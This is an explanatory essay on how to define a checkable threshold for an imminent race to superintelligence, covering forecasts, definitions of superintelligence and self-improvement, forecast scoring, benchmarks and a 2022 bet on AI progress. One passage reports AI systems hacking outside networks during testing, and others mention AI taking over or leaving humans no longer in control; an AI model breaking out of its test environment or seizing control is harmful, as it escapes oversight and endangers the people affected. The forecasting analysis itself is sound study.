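# How to define a checkable threshold for an imminent race to superintelligence

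## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

A race to superintelligence is a contest among companies or states to be first to build AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many forecasters expect such a race to become obvious within a few years, and some think it already is. Most public versions of this forecast lack a checkable threshold. A checkable threshold is a condition that believers and doubters both accept before the event and can use afterwards to determine who was right, such as a particular measurement reaching a particular level by a particular date.

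Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do) had begun. He predicted that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. A synopsis from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) adds that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

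These predictions are not equally easy to check. A government project either exists or it doesn't, though it might be secret. It is much harder to think of an observation that would show that a race has not begun. The prediction about graduates falls in between. A reading group graded the essay a year later, and *Retrospective Book Review* concludes that the machines had certainly outpaced graduates at homework and exams. Whether they had outpaced graduates in a first job is a separate question, and Aschenbrenner's wording could mean either.

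Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future tend to be vague, so they wrote *AI 2027*, a dated scenario with numbers in it. That November they added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. A month later their group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Less than a year after that, the group's forecast was back at 2027.

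Recent developments have made the question a current one in December 2026. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Days later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can do all AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can do all expert desk work, will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. The podcaster Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly next year (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns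 the automation of AI research and does not establish whether that automation leads to superintelligence. OpenAI's own figures show only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). In the same weeks an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (the Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof after a computer had checked every step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a second essay on the need to "pace" the most advanced AI, which *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes.

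### The same facts, two verdicts

Suppose two readers who believe all the same news are judging the claim that by the end of 2026 it will be obvious that a race to superintelligence is under way.

The first reader marks it true. METR estimates that one leading company has roughly doubled its pace. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* admits that the company makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, have both said that AI may have reached the "singularity", the point after which people can no longer predict where the technology will go.

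The second reader marks it false, partly from the same documents. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position. A company in the middle of a race would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI also says it wants many firms to compete, rather than a race with a single winner. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus finds the idea that AI has passed the singularity "laughable", which makes it hard to call a race obvious.

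Both readers have their facts right, but they disagree about how close superintelligence must be to count as imminent, whether a competitor that pauses is still racing, and who has to find the race obvious.

The same disagreement occurs in real disputes. Musk pointed to incidents in which AI systems hacked outside networks. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributed the same break-ins to companies' failure to seal off a test environment. Years earlier, Karnofsky wrote in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that AI researchers would disagree about whether a given new result was huge or a minor advance. He concluded that nobody could draw a chart of AI "impressiveness" with a vertical axis that experts would accept.

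The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Live Science that people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so the feeling of being at a critical moment is no evidence of one. That seems right about feelings, but it is a weaker objection to relying on measurements. An exponential has the same percentage growth rate everywhere, so an observer can detect a sustained rise in that rate as it happens.

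### Superintelligence, race and recursive self-improvement

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

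Later writers have set different thresholds. In *AI 2027*, an ASI must be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, so a single exception would make the forecast false. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, requires a system more capable than large organisations of humans. An AI could be better at chemistry than any individual chemist and still not meet that threshold.

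Differences like these can shift forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions.

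A race means that two or more companies or states are speeding up work towards superintelligence because they fear a rival will get there first. Companies also speed up because customers pay them to, which isn't a race in this sense but can look identical from outside. A race can be under way long before anyone is close to winning it, so the claims that a race is under way and that superintelligence is close need separate evidence.

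Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI does a large share of the work of building better AI, so that progress speeds up further progress. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected six decades of definitions of RSI and related ideas, and found that most of the terms never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recently gave two definitions, a "maximalist" one in which an AI can design its own successor without human help, and a "prosaic" one in which AI produces a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity.

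The two senses of RSI differ enough to support contradictory claims about whether it has arrived. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the maximalist sense and concludes, "We are not there yet." After METR's estimate came out, the journalist Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had largely met its own definition of RSI. That claim is defensible if RSI is meant in the prosaic sense, but wrong if it is meant in the maximalist one. Mowshowitz grants that RSI has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

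### From a claim to a ruling

To operationalise a claim is to restate it so that specified observations can settle whether it is true. Paul Christiano did this in 2018 for the vague idea of a "slow takeoff". His definition, which Cunningham reproduces, is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone can check this against economic statistics. The choice of number still matters. William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, and Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth above 30%, so growth of 25% would meet Nordhaus's definition but not Davidson's.

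The threshold is the stated condition, and resolution is the ruling on whether the forecast came true under criteria the parties fixed in advance. Christiano's test can be resolved clearly, but only after the economy has doubled. Someone who wants a warning before then needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know.

A proxy can raise a false alarm, where the threshold is crossed but no race is imminent, or it can miss a real race. The lead time is the interval between the crossing and the arrival of ASI, and it may be short. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that the timing will stay uncertain until ASI is imminent or already exists. If so, a threshold that can be crossed only once the timing is certain gives almost no lead time.

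### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has about 2,500 questions at doctoral level. A score measures performance on those tasks and is only weak evidence of performance on others. In July 2026, while AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, the top-ranked model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which people score close to 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

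A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by "stitching" benchmarks together. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then picks the values that bring the predicted scores, 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), closest to the models' actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. Because models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, though, and no score is defined as superintelligent. Indices can also rank models differently. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, observed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the index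 of another tester, Artificial Analysis. Anyone defining a threshold by which company is ahead would have to specify which index to use.

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives an AI the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter test. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, though the AI may need only ten minutes.

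The measure is easy to understand, which may be why people rely on it so heavily. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks a computer can grade are tidier than real work, and that usage data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who have used the measure in their own forecasting, could not say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* what horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

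### How a forecast gets its score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecast is a probability p, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference, (p − outcome)², and lower is better. If two people give an event 30% and 70%, and it happens, they score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

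Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so announcing any other number worsens their expected score. A single score is weak evidence of skill because it may reflect luck, so judges average scores over many forecasts.

The formula needs an outcome. Suppose that the reader who marked the claim true had given it 70% and the other reader had given it 30%. The first takes the outcome to be 1 and claims a score of 0.09. The second takes it to be 0 and claims (0.3 − 0)², which is also 0.09, so both claim a good record.

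A forecast with a number and a date can still be too vague to score. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. A 60% forecast would score 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. But suppose that in 2028 a model does everything except approve the budget, and an engineer restarts the run twice after a crash. To score the forecast, someone would have to decide whether the model "fully" trained its successor.

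### Who needs a threshold

People who bet have the clearest need for a checkable threshold, because the loser has a reason to look for an interpretation of the terms that makes them the winner. Bettors usually guard against this by naming specific feats in advance, as in a 2022 bet on AI progress.

Other people's plans depend on the answer. Sarma and colleagues want governments to tie their plans to concrete triggers, and suggest two that should make planners doubt any long timeline: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI proposes that developers pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, and concedes that applying such standards will take some judgement. A reader commenting on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* warns that if nobody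 has settled in advance when to declare an emergency, or who declares it, the argument over whether to do so could use up much of the time that remains.

Thresholds also matter for judging forecasters' records. So few AGI forecasts have resolved that, as Sarma and colleagues point out, there is little to calibrate anyone against. The anonymous *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true. It lists as falsified Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. None did, but "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and somebody who says 55% expects to be wrong 45 times in a hundred. The Brier score for that miss is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

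## Splitting the claim into parts that can be observed

The claim that a race to superintelligence will be obvious within a few years combines three claims: superintelligence is near, rivals are racing to build it, and some group of people can see this. People who argue about the combined claim often have only one of the three in mind.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described how people in forecasting tournaments sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong political views took this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The teams did find evidence of polonium. The best forecasters had given a higher probability because they had thought of several ways it could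 have got there, only one of which was an Israeli assassination. People could easily make the same mistake with "Is there a race to superintelligence?" by answering "Should governments be worried?" instead.

### Near, racing and obvious

ASI can be near without a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if the main aim behind its decisions about frontier AI is to get to AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, faster than others. A company with an unbeatable lead could build ASI without racing in this sense, and so could a joint project of several governments.

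A race can also run while ASI is still far off, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that one may start well before the systems at stake are imminent. They think a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. Their finish line is AI that gives its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Rivals who believe in that finish line could race towards it for decades.

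It matters who is racing, because people who disagree about whether there is a race may be thinking of different competitors. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Outsiders can check all of this, unlike motives. But the evidence bears mostly on a race between states. If companies were competing hard for talent, one would expect researchers to switch employers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction, and that the AGI race that does exist is mainly between companies based in the US. More than a year later Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence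 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

ASI could be near, and rivals could be racing to build it, without many people outside the companies noticing. Sarma and colleagues describe a view in which AI speeds up AI research inside a laboratory before the results reach the economy, so outsiders see little until late. Karnofsky was unsure whether transformative AI would feel "on the way" long before it arrived.

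People can also believe there is a race when there isn't one. Rendall and colleagues report that a narrative has taken hold in the US that the race has begun. Donald Trump proclaims, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An official could be certain both that there is a race and that ASI is far off. Calling a claim obvious implies that it is true, so it is better to measure what share of a named group says it believes the claim, and to check separately whether the group is right.

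Beliefs about a race can also help cause one. In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables, where only the order of the numbers matters, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, as long as its rival stays out. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by staying out. Racing therefore benefits a state only if its rival also races, so a government that comes to believe its rival is racing has a reason to start. Sarma and colleagues give a precedent from the chip industry. Gordon Moore said that his observation about the pace of progress in chips had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace. Announcing that the world has crossed a race threshold might similarly push states to race.

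### The arithmetic of joining the parts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that ASI is near. If it is near, she gives an 80% chance that rivals are racing for it. If both are true, she gives a 60% chance that the named group finds this obvious. Her probability for the whole claim is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%. The other 76% is split among the three ways the claim could fail.

| What turns out to be the case | Working | Chance |
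|---|---|---|
| ASI is not near | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |
| ASI is near, but nobody is racing | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| ASI is near and rivals are racing, but the group doesn't see it | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 16% |
| ASI is near, rivals are racing and the group sees it | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 24% |

Two people can accept every number here and still disagree about the overall claim. One takes "a race to superintelligence is coming" to mean that ASI is near and rivals are racing, and gives it 40%. The other also requires the race to be obvious, gives it 24%, and accuses the first of hype.

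If someone asks only whether rivals are racing, the forecaster also needs the chance of a race if ASI is *not* near. If she puts that at 60%, her overall chance of a race is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. She can then say without contradiction that a race is probably under way and that the headline is probably false.

Agreement on the headline forecast can be just as misleading. Suppose one forecaster answers the same three questions with 30%, 90% and 90%, and another answers 90%, 90% and 30%. Both get 24% and would accept a bet at the same odds. But the first thinks ASI is probably a long way off, while the second thinks it is almost certainly near and that hardly anyone will see it coming. The headline forecasts hide this difference, which seems to me the best reason to ask about the parts.

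In the table, ASI is near and rivals are racing for it in 40 of every 100 cases, and the group doesn't see this in 16 of those 40. A threshold that requires the race to be obvious to the group would therefore miss two in five real races.

The group would also raise false alarms. Suppose the group wrongly finds an imminent race obvious in a fifth of the cases where ASI isn't near, and never makes this mistake when ASI is near but nobody is racing. That adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, to the 24% of cases in which the group is right. The group then sees an imminent race in 34% of cases and is wrong in about three in ten of them.

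### Two clocks in "within a few years"

"Within a few years" can refer to the time until AI crosses the threshold, or to the time between that crossing and the arrival of ASI. A forecaster can expect one to be short and the other long. Suppose Ana expects the crossing at the start of 2027 and ASI ten years later, while Ben expects the crossing at the start of 2030 and ASI six months after that. Ana has the shorter timeline to the threshold, even though she expects ASI six and a half years later than Ben does.

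Both lead times have defenders. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, on which diminishing returns or shortages of hardware and data might put a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and development and superintelligence. Mowshowitz expects AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the step from human-level AI to superintelligence into slow takeoffs, which take decades or centuries, moderate ones, which take months or years, and fast ones, which take minutes to days. If a fast takeoff is possible, a threshold at human-level AI may be crossed too late to serve as a warning.

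The lead time also needs a clear end. Mowshowitz lists several events that people might be counting down to, including a system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. For anyone who wants time to act, the lead time ends at the point of no return, which could come before ASI under some definitions. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use and its effects on society, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may, they note, both be right. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories took two to four decades to appear, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

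A recent exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces shows how easily a warning can give a time range but leave readers unsure which event it refers to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, reacting to METR's estimate, wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3–12 months. Another commentator asked what people mean by "no longer in control". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment.

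A smaller problem is choosing the date from which to measure lead time. If a company crosses a threshold in August and an evaluator publishes the evidence in November, only nine months of a twelve-month lead time remain when the public learns of it. Either date works, as long as the definition specifies which one to use.

### Evidence-based and outcome-based thresholds

"Imminent" is a claim about the future, so it is hard to check in the present. A weather office issues a storm warning based on current pressure readings, but whether the storm was imminent depends on whether it arrives. A threshold for an imminent race can likewise be based on present indicators or on whether the race later happens.

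An evidence-based threshold is crossed once specified evidence exists, such as a particular measurement of how much AI research AI is doing. The parties can rule on it straight away, but it can raise a false alarm. An outcome-based threshold also requires ASI to arrive, for example within three years of that evidence. This is closer to what "imminent" means, but it can't serve as a warning, because if the evidence appears in December 2028, nobody can confirm the claim until ASI exists or reject it until December 2031.

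*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". If a threshold is based on outcomes, it takes a long time to learn whether a forecast was accurate, while a threshold based on evidence requires proxies that are hard to find.

Even forecasters with perfect judgement would raise false alarms. Suppose "imminent" means that ASI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and that forecasters whose probabilities are exactly right raise the alarm as soon as the chance reaches that level. ASI would then miss the three-year deadline after half of their alarms, even though the forecasters were right to raise them. Raising the threshold to 90% would cut false alarms to one in ten, but the alarm would come later and leave less time to act. There may also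 be only one alarm, and a single false alarm wouldn't show that the threshold was bad.

A real race that stalls is harder to deal with. Suppose that the evidence appears in 2028, two companies really are racing, and in 2029 the work stops. There are many ways this could happen:

- Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a missile strike could halt development at a data centre almost instantly, and that a rival's approaching victory would be a strong incentive for one.
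- Rendall and colleagues warn that a race makes war over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely.
- Sarma and colleagues mention a technical plateau, tighter credit and public backlash.
- Governments or the companies themselves might agree to slow down. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 explicitly assume that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

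An outcome-based threshold makes the claim false in all of these cases. That is reasonable if AI hit a plateau, because ASI wasn't near. It is much less reasonable if governments stopped the race because they believed the warning, since stopping the race doesn't show that the warning was wrong. The two cases can look alike, because companies that have stopped making progress give up very little by signing an agreement to pause.

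The simplest fix is to still count the threshold as crossed and decide separately whether ASI has arrived. The parties can agree in advance on events that would cancel the second question, such as a treaty limiting the training of new models or the destruction of a stated share of the world's AI chips. Doubters should insist on a short list, because every event on it gives believers a way to avoid being shown wrong.

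### Ord's hikers and the case for a vague threshold

So far I have assumed that precision is worth having. The philosopher Toby Ord has given the best argument I know of that its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. In 2026 he argued for "broad timelines", meaning that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. His threshold is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, and he gave three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

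Ord compares people thinking about AGI to hikers planning to climb a mountain whose peak rises above the clouds. Human-level AI is the cloud, and superintelligence is the clear air above it. The hikers bring ropes for the cloud and cameras for the view above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are in the cloud yet. Visibility gradually falls to a few metres. Eventually the haze is gone and they agree that they are above the cloud, but nobody can say when they entered or left it. Ord says both ideas are useful for planning a route but much less useful at the edges.

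A reader objected that Ord's three examples differ and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", just as they have argued about whether AGI has already arrived. It is also unclear how to tell the permanently unemployable from the unemployed. The reader wanted milestones that people could measure without controversy.

Ord granted that his examples were vague and that one could be met without the others, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to do useful work, such as solving alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). If he used a verifiable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for this work. Forecasters would also get stuck on the last 1% of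 jobs, because the law might reserve some of them for humans or clients might want to deal with a person. Neither has much to do with how powerful AI is.

The point about the last 1% is strong, and crisp definitions can also err in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues suspect that prediction markets give earlier dates than expert surveys partly because market criteria must be narrow enough to check, and narrow targets are easier to hit. In early 2026, the community forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033, while the median in the survey of AI researchers was 2047.

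I find Ord's point about the second forecast less convincing. Even with a vague threshold, somebody has to decide how the observable facts relate to what matters, but they do it afterwards, when they know which answer suits them. A crisp threshold makes people decide in advance. The hikers also don't need to know where the cloud begins, because ropes are cheap. Halting an industry is expensive, so although Ord thinks it is already getting misty, people whom a government asks to do it will want to know whether they are in the cloud.

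Measurable milestones make a threshold easier to check, but they involve what Tetlock calls a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. Such questions tend to be about small things. For example, policymakers want to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament can ask only whether, say, Chinese and Japanese forces will clash around certain islands.

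Tetlock's remedy is to ask several small questions that each bear a little on the big one. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the answers might not add up, since a country can have a local reason for each act. Tetlock conceded that the answers prove nothing by themselves, but said they raise or lower the probability of the larger claim. For example, suppose someone gives the race claim a probability of 24%, which is odds of 24 to 76, and then learns of something three times as likely to happen if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 72 to 76, or about 49%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to about 74%.

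Researchers have tried to choose questions on this basis. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters. From the interviews they developed 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk, then estimated how much each question would reveal about whether AI will cause human extinction. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* similarly proposes modeling mathematically how relevant a rigorous question is to the claim that a decision depends on.

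People could satisfy both Ord and his reader by keeping Ord's vague event as the thing they care about and choosing a threshold they can measure. Before the event, the parties write down how likely they think it is if AI crosses the threshold and how likely if it doesn't. If the two probabilities are almost the same, the threshold is precise but of little use for predicting the event.

### What to settle before choosing an indicator

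Someone drafting a threshold has several decisions to make before looking at any benchmark or company report.

1. **Whether to ask one question or several.** Separate questions show where people disagree, but each one needs its own wording and ruling. If there is room for only one, nearness is the part to keep, since a race with no end in sight is a less urgent matter.

2. **Who the runners are.** "Two of the five largest American AI companies" and "the governments of the US and China" call for different evidence, and the answer may be yes for one pair and no for the other.

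3. **Whether "obvious" should stay in.** Two people who accept a threshold beforehand have already agreed on what would convince them, so they can drop the word. In a forecast about how governments will react it has to stay. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically, so officials may not treat a crossing as obvious just because forecasters do.

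4. **Which dates to use.** The wording needs a deadline for the crossing, a maximum lead time, and the events that start and stop the lead-time clock.

5. **Whether evidence is enough.** If the threshold also requires ASI to arrive, the parties have to wait for the ruling and agree on what happens if the race stalls.

6. **Which error is worse.** A planner whose response is cheap, such as hiring a few more analysts, can put up with many false alarms. One whose response is to shut down data centres can't, and will have to accept a later warning and more misses.

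It also helps to look for ways to satisfy the draft wording without a real race. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures of forecasting questions. For example, if the wording requires two companies to announce that they are building superintelligence as fast as they can, two press releases would satisfy it.

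## Thresholds based on what AI systems can do

One way to judge how near superintelligence is would be to list feats that AI can't yet achieve and check when it achieves them. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet money on such a list in April 2022. They lost, and Barnett later decided that most of the feats had been bad choices.

### The bet against crunch time

A post on the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that the world was already in "crunch time", with three to seven years left before AI systems became extremely dangerous. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to pull a "fire alarm". In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

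Barnett and Besiroglu named seven events and bet that fewer than two would happen by a deadline. Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Forum member Tomás B. accepted the first version, with each side risking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

| Event | What the fine print required | Position in December 2026 |
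|---|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on all of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | A public document showing more than 80% in every subject | Overall averages passed 80% by 2023, but the event needs all 57 scores |
| A company trains one model on an enormous scale | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1bn at the cheapest of three cloud companies' prices | Probably met on cost, though only an outside estimate can settle it |
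| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style school problems | No calculator and no running of code | Met |
| AI scores above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Only the first answer counts, and it must pass every test case | Usually counted as met |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Questions that were clearly not in the training data | Met in July 2025 |
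| A robot loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes | Fewer than 1% errors from natural starting positions, in less than 120% of a person's time | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla's own figures, covering normal weather and roads and counting mistakes that a human driver prevented | Apparently not met |

The results on MATH and the olympiad were enough to lose the 2026 version of the bet. AI has passed the tests that can be done on a computer, but apparently not the two that take place in kitchens and on roads.

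The fine print was long, but some of the wording was still loose. The training event had two thresholds, $1bn and 10^30 operations, that were far apart. If a chip costs $3 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $1bn buys about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than 10^30. The 10^30 threshold was therefore redundant, because a training run would reach $1bn first. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer, a reader told Barnett that he might be about to lose, and Barnett explained that the $1bn referred to the cost of a single training run, not the price of the machine. Another reader asked why the driving event covered only Tesla, when a rival such as Waymo might get there first.

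The bet was over long before either deadline. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems. Before that, he had seen only the ones picked out for blog posts. Many needed little more than a formula and some substitution, and the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

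Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. In March, nobody had shown that any of the seven events had happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject. He had written that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Both men conceded because they expected the criteria to resolve against them, so the bet ended without the criteria having to be resolved.

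In his retrospective, Barnett criticized nearly every item, though he still thought he had been right about the one involving dishes. Guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU, and scores were already on course for 90% within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would have met the second event. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were simple. APPS accepted some wrong programs because its test cases didn't catch them. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla event required less than he had intended.

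Barnett may have been too harsh on MMLU. One reader replied that ordinary people score about 35% on it and experts about 90%, so 80% isn't a low bar for a person. But a score that is hard for people to reach needn't be hard for AI. Barnett had also judged the difficulty of several tests from what others said about them, so anyone adopting a benchmark as a threshold should at least read a random sample of its questions first.

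### What the odds tested

Several readers complained that the bet didn't contradict the post it was answering. If the taker gives probability p to two events happening by the deadline, the expected profit in the 2030 version is 500p − 1,500(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above 75%. In the 2026 version, p has to be above 50%. The post claimed only "more than 30%", so someone could agree with it and still turn down both bets.

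Barnett replied that the seven events fall well short of AGI, so a person who gives crunch time a 30% probability should give the events a much higher one. Whether he was right depends on how likely the events are if it isn't crunch time. Suppose there is a 95% chance that two of the events happen if it is crunch time, and a chance x if it isn't. The total probability is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7x. It reaches 50% when x is 31%, which such a person could easily accept. It reaches 75% only when x is 66%, so to take the 2030 version, the person must think two events have about a two-thirds chance of happening even if it isn't crunch time.

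The reply therefore works better for the 2026 version, but that version's January 2026 deadline falls early in the window of three to seven years from April 2022, which runs from April 2025 to April 2029. A believer who expected crunch time to end in 2028 might not have expected two events so soon.

The odds also did not show that the two sides disagreed about the events, since Barnett and Helm-Burger could both have thought two events more likely than not. Barnett said after making the 2030 bet that he was more than 50% likely to lose it. If his chance of losing was 60%, his expected profit was still $300 (0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500).

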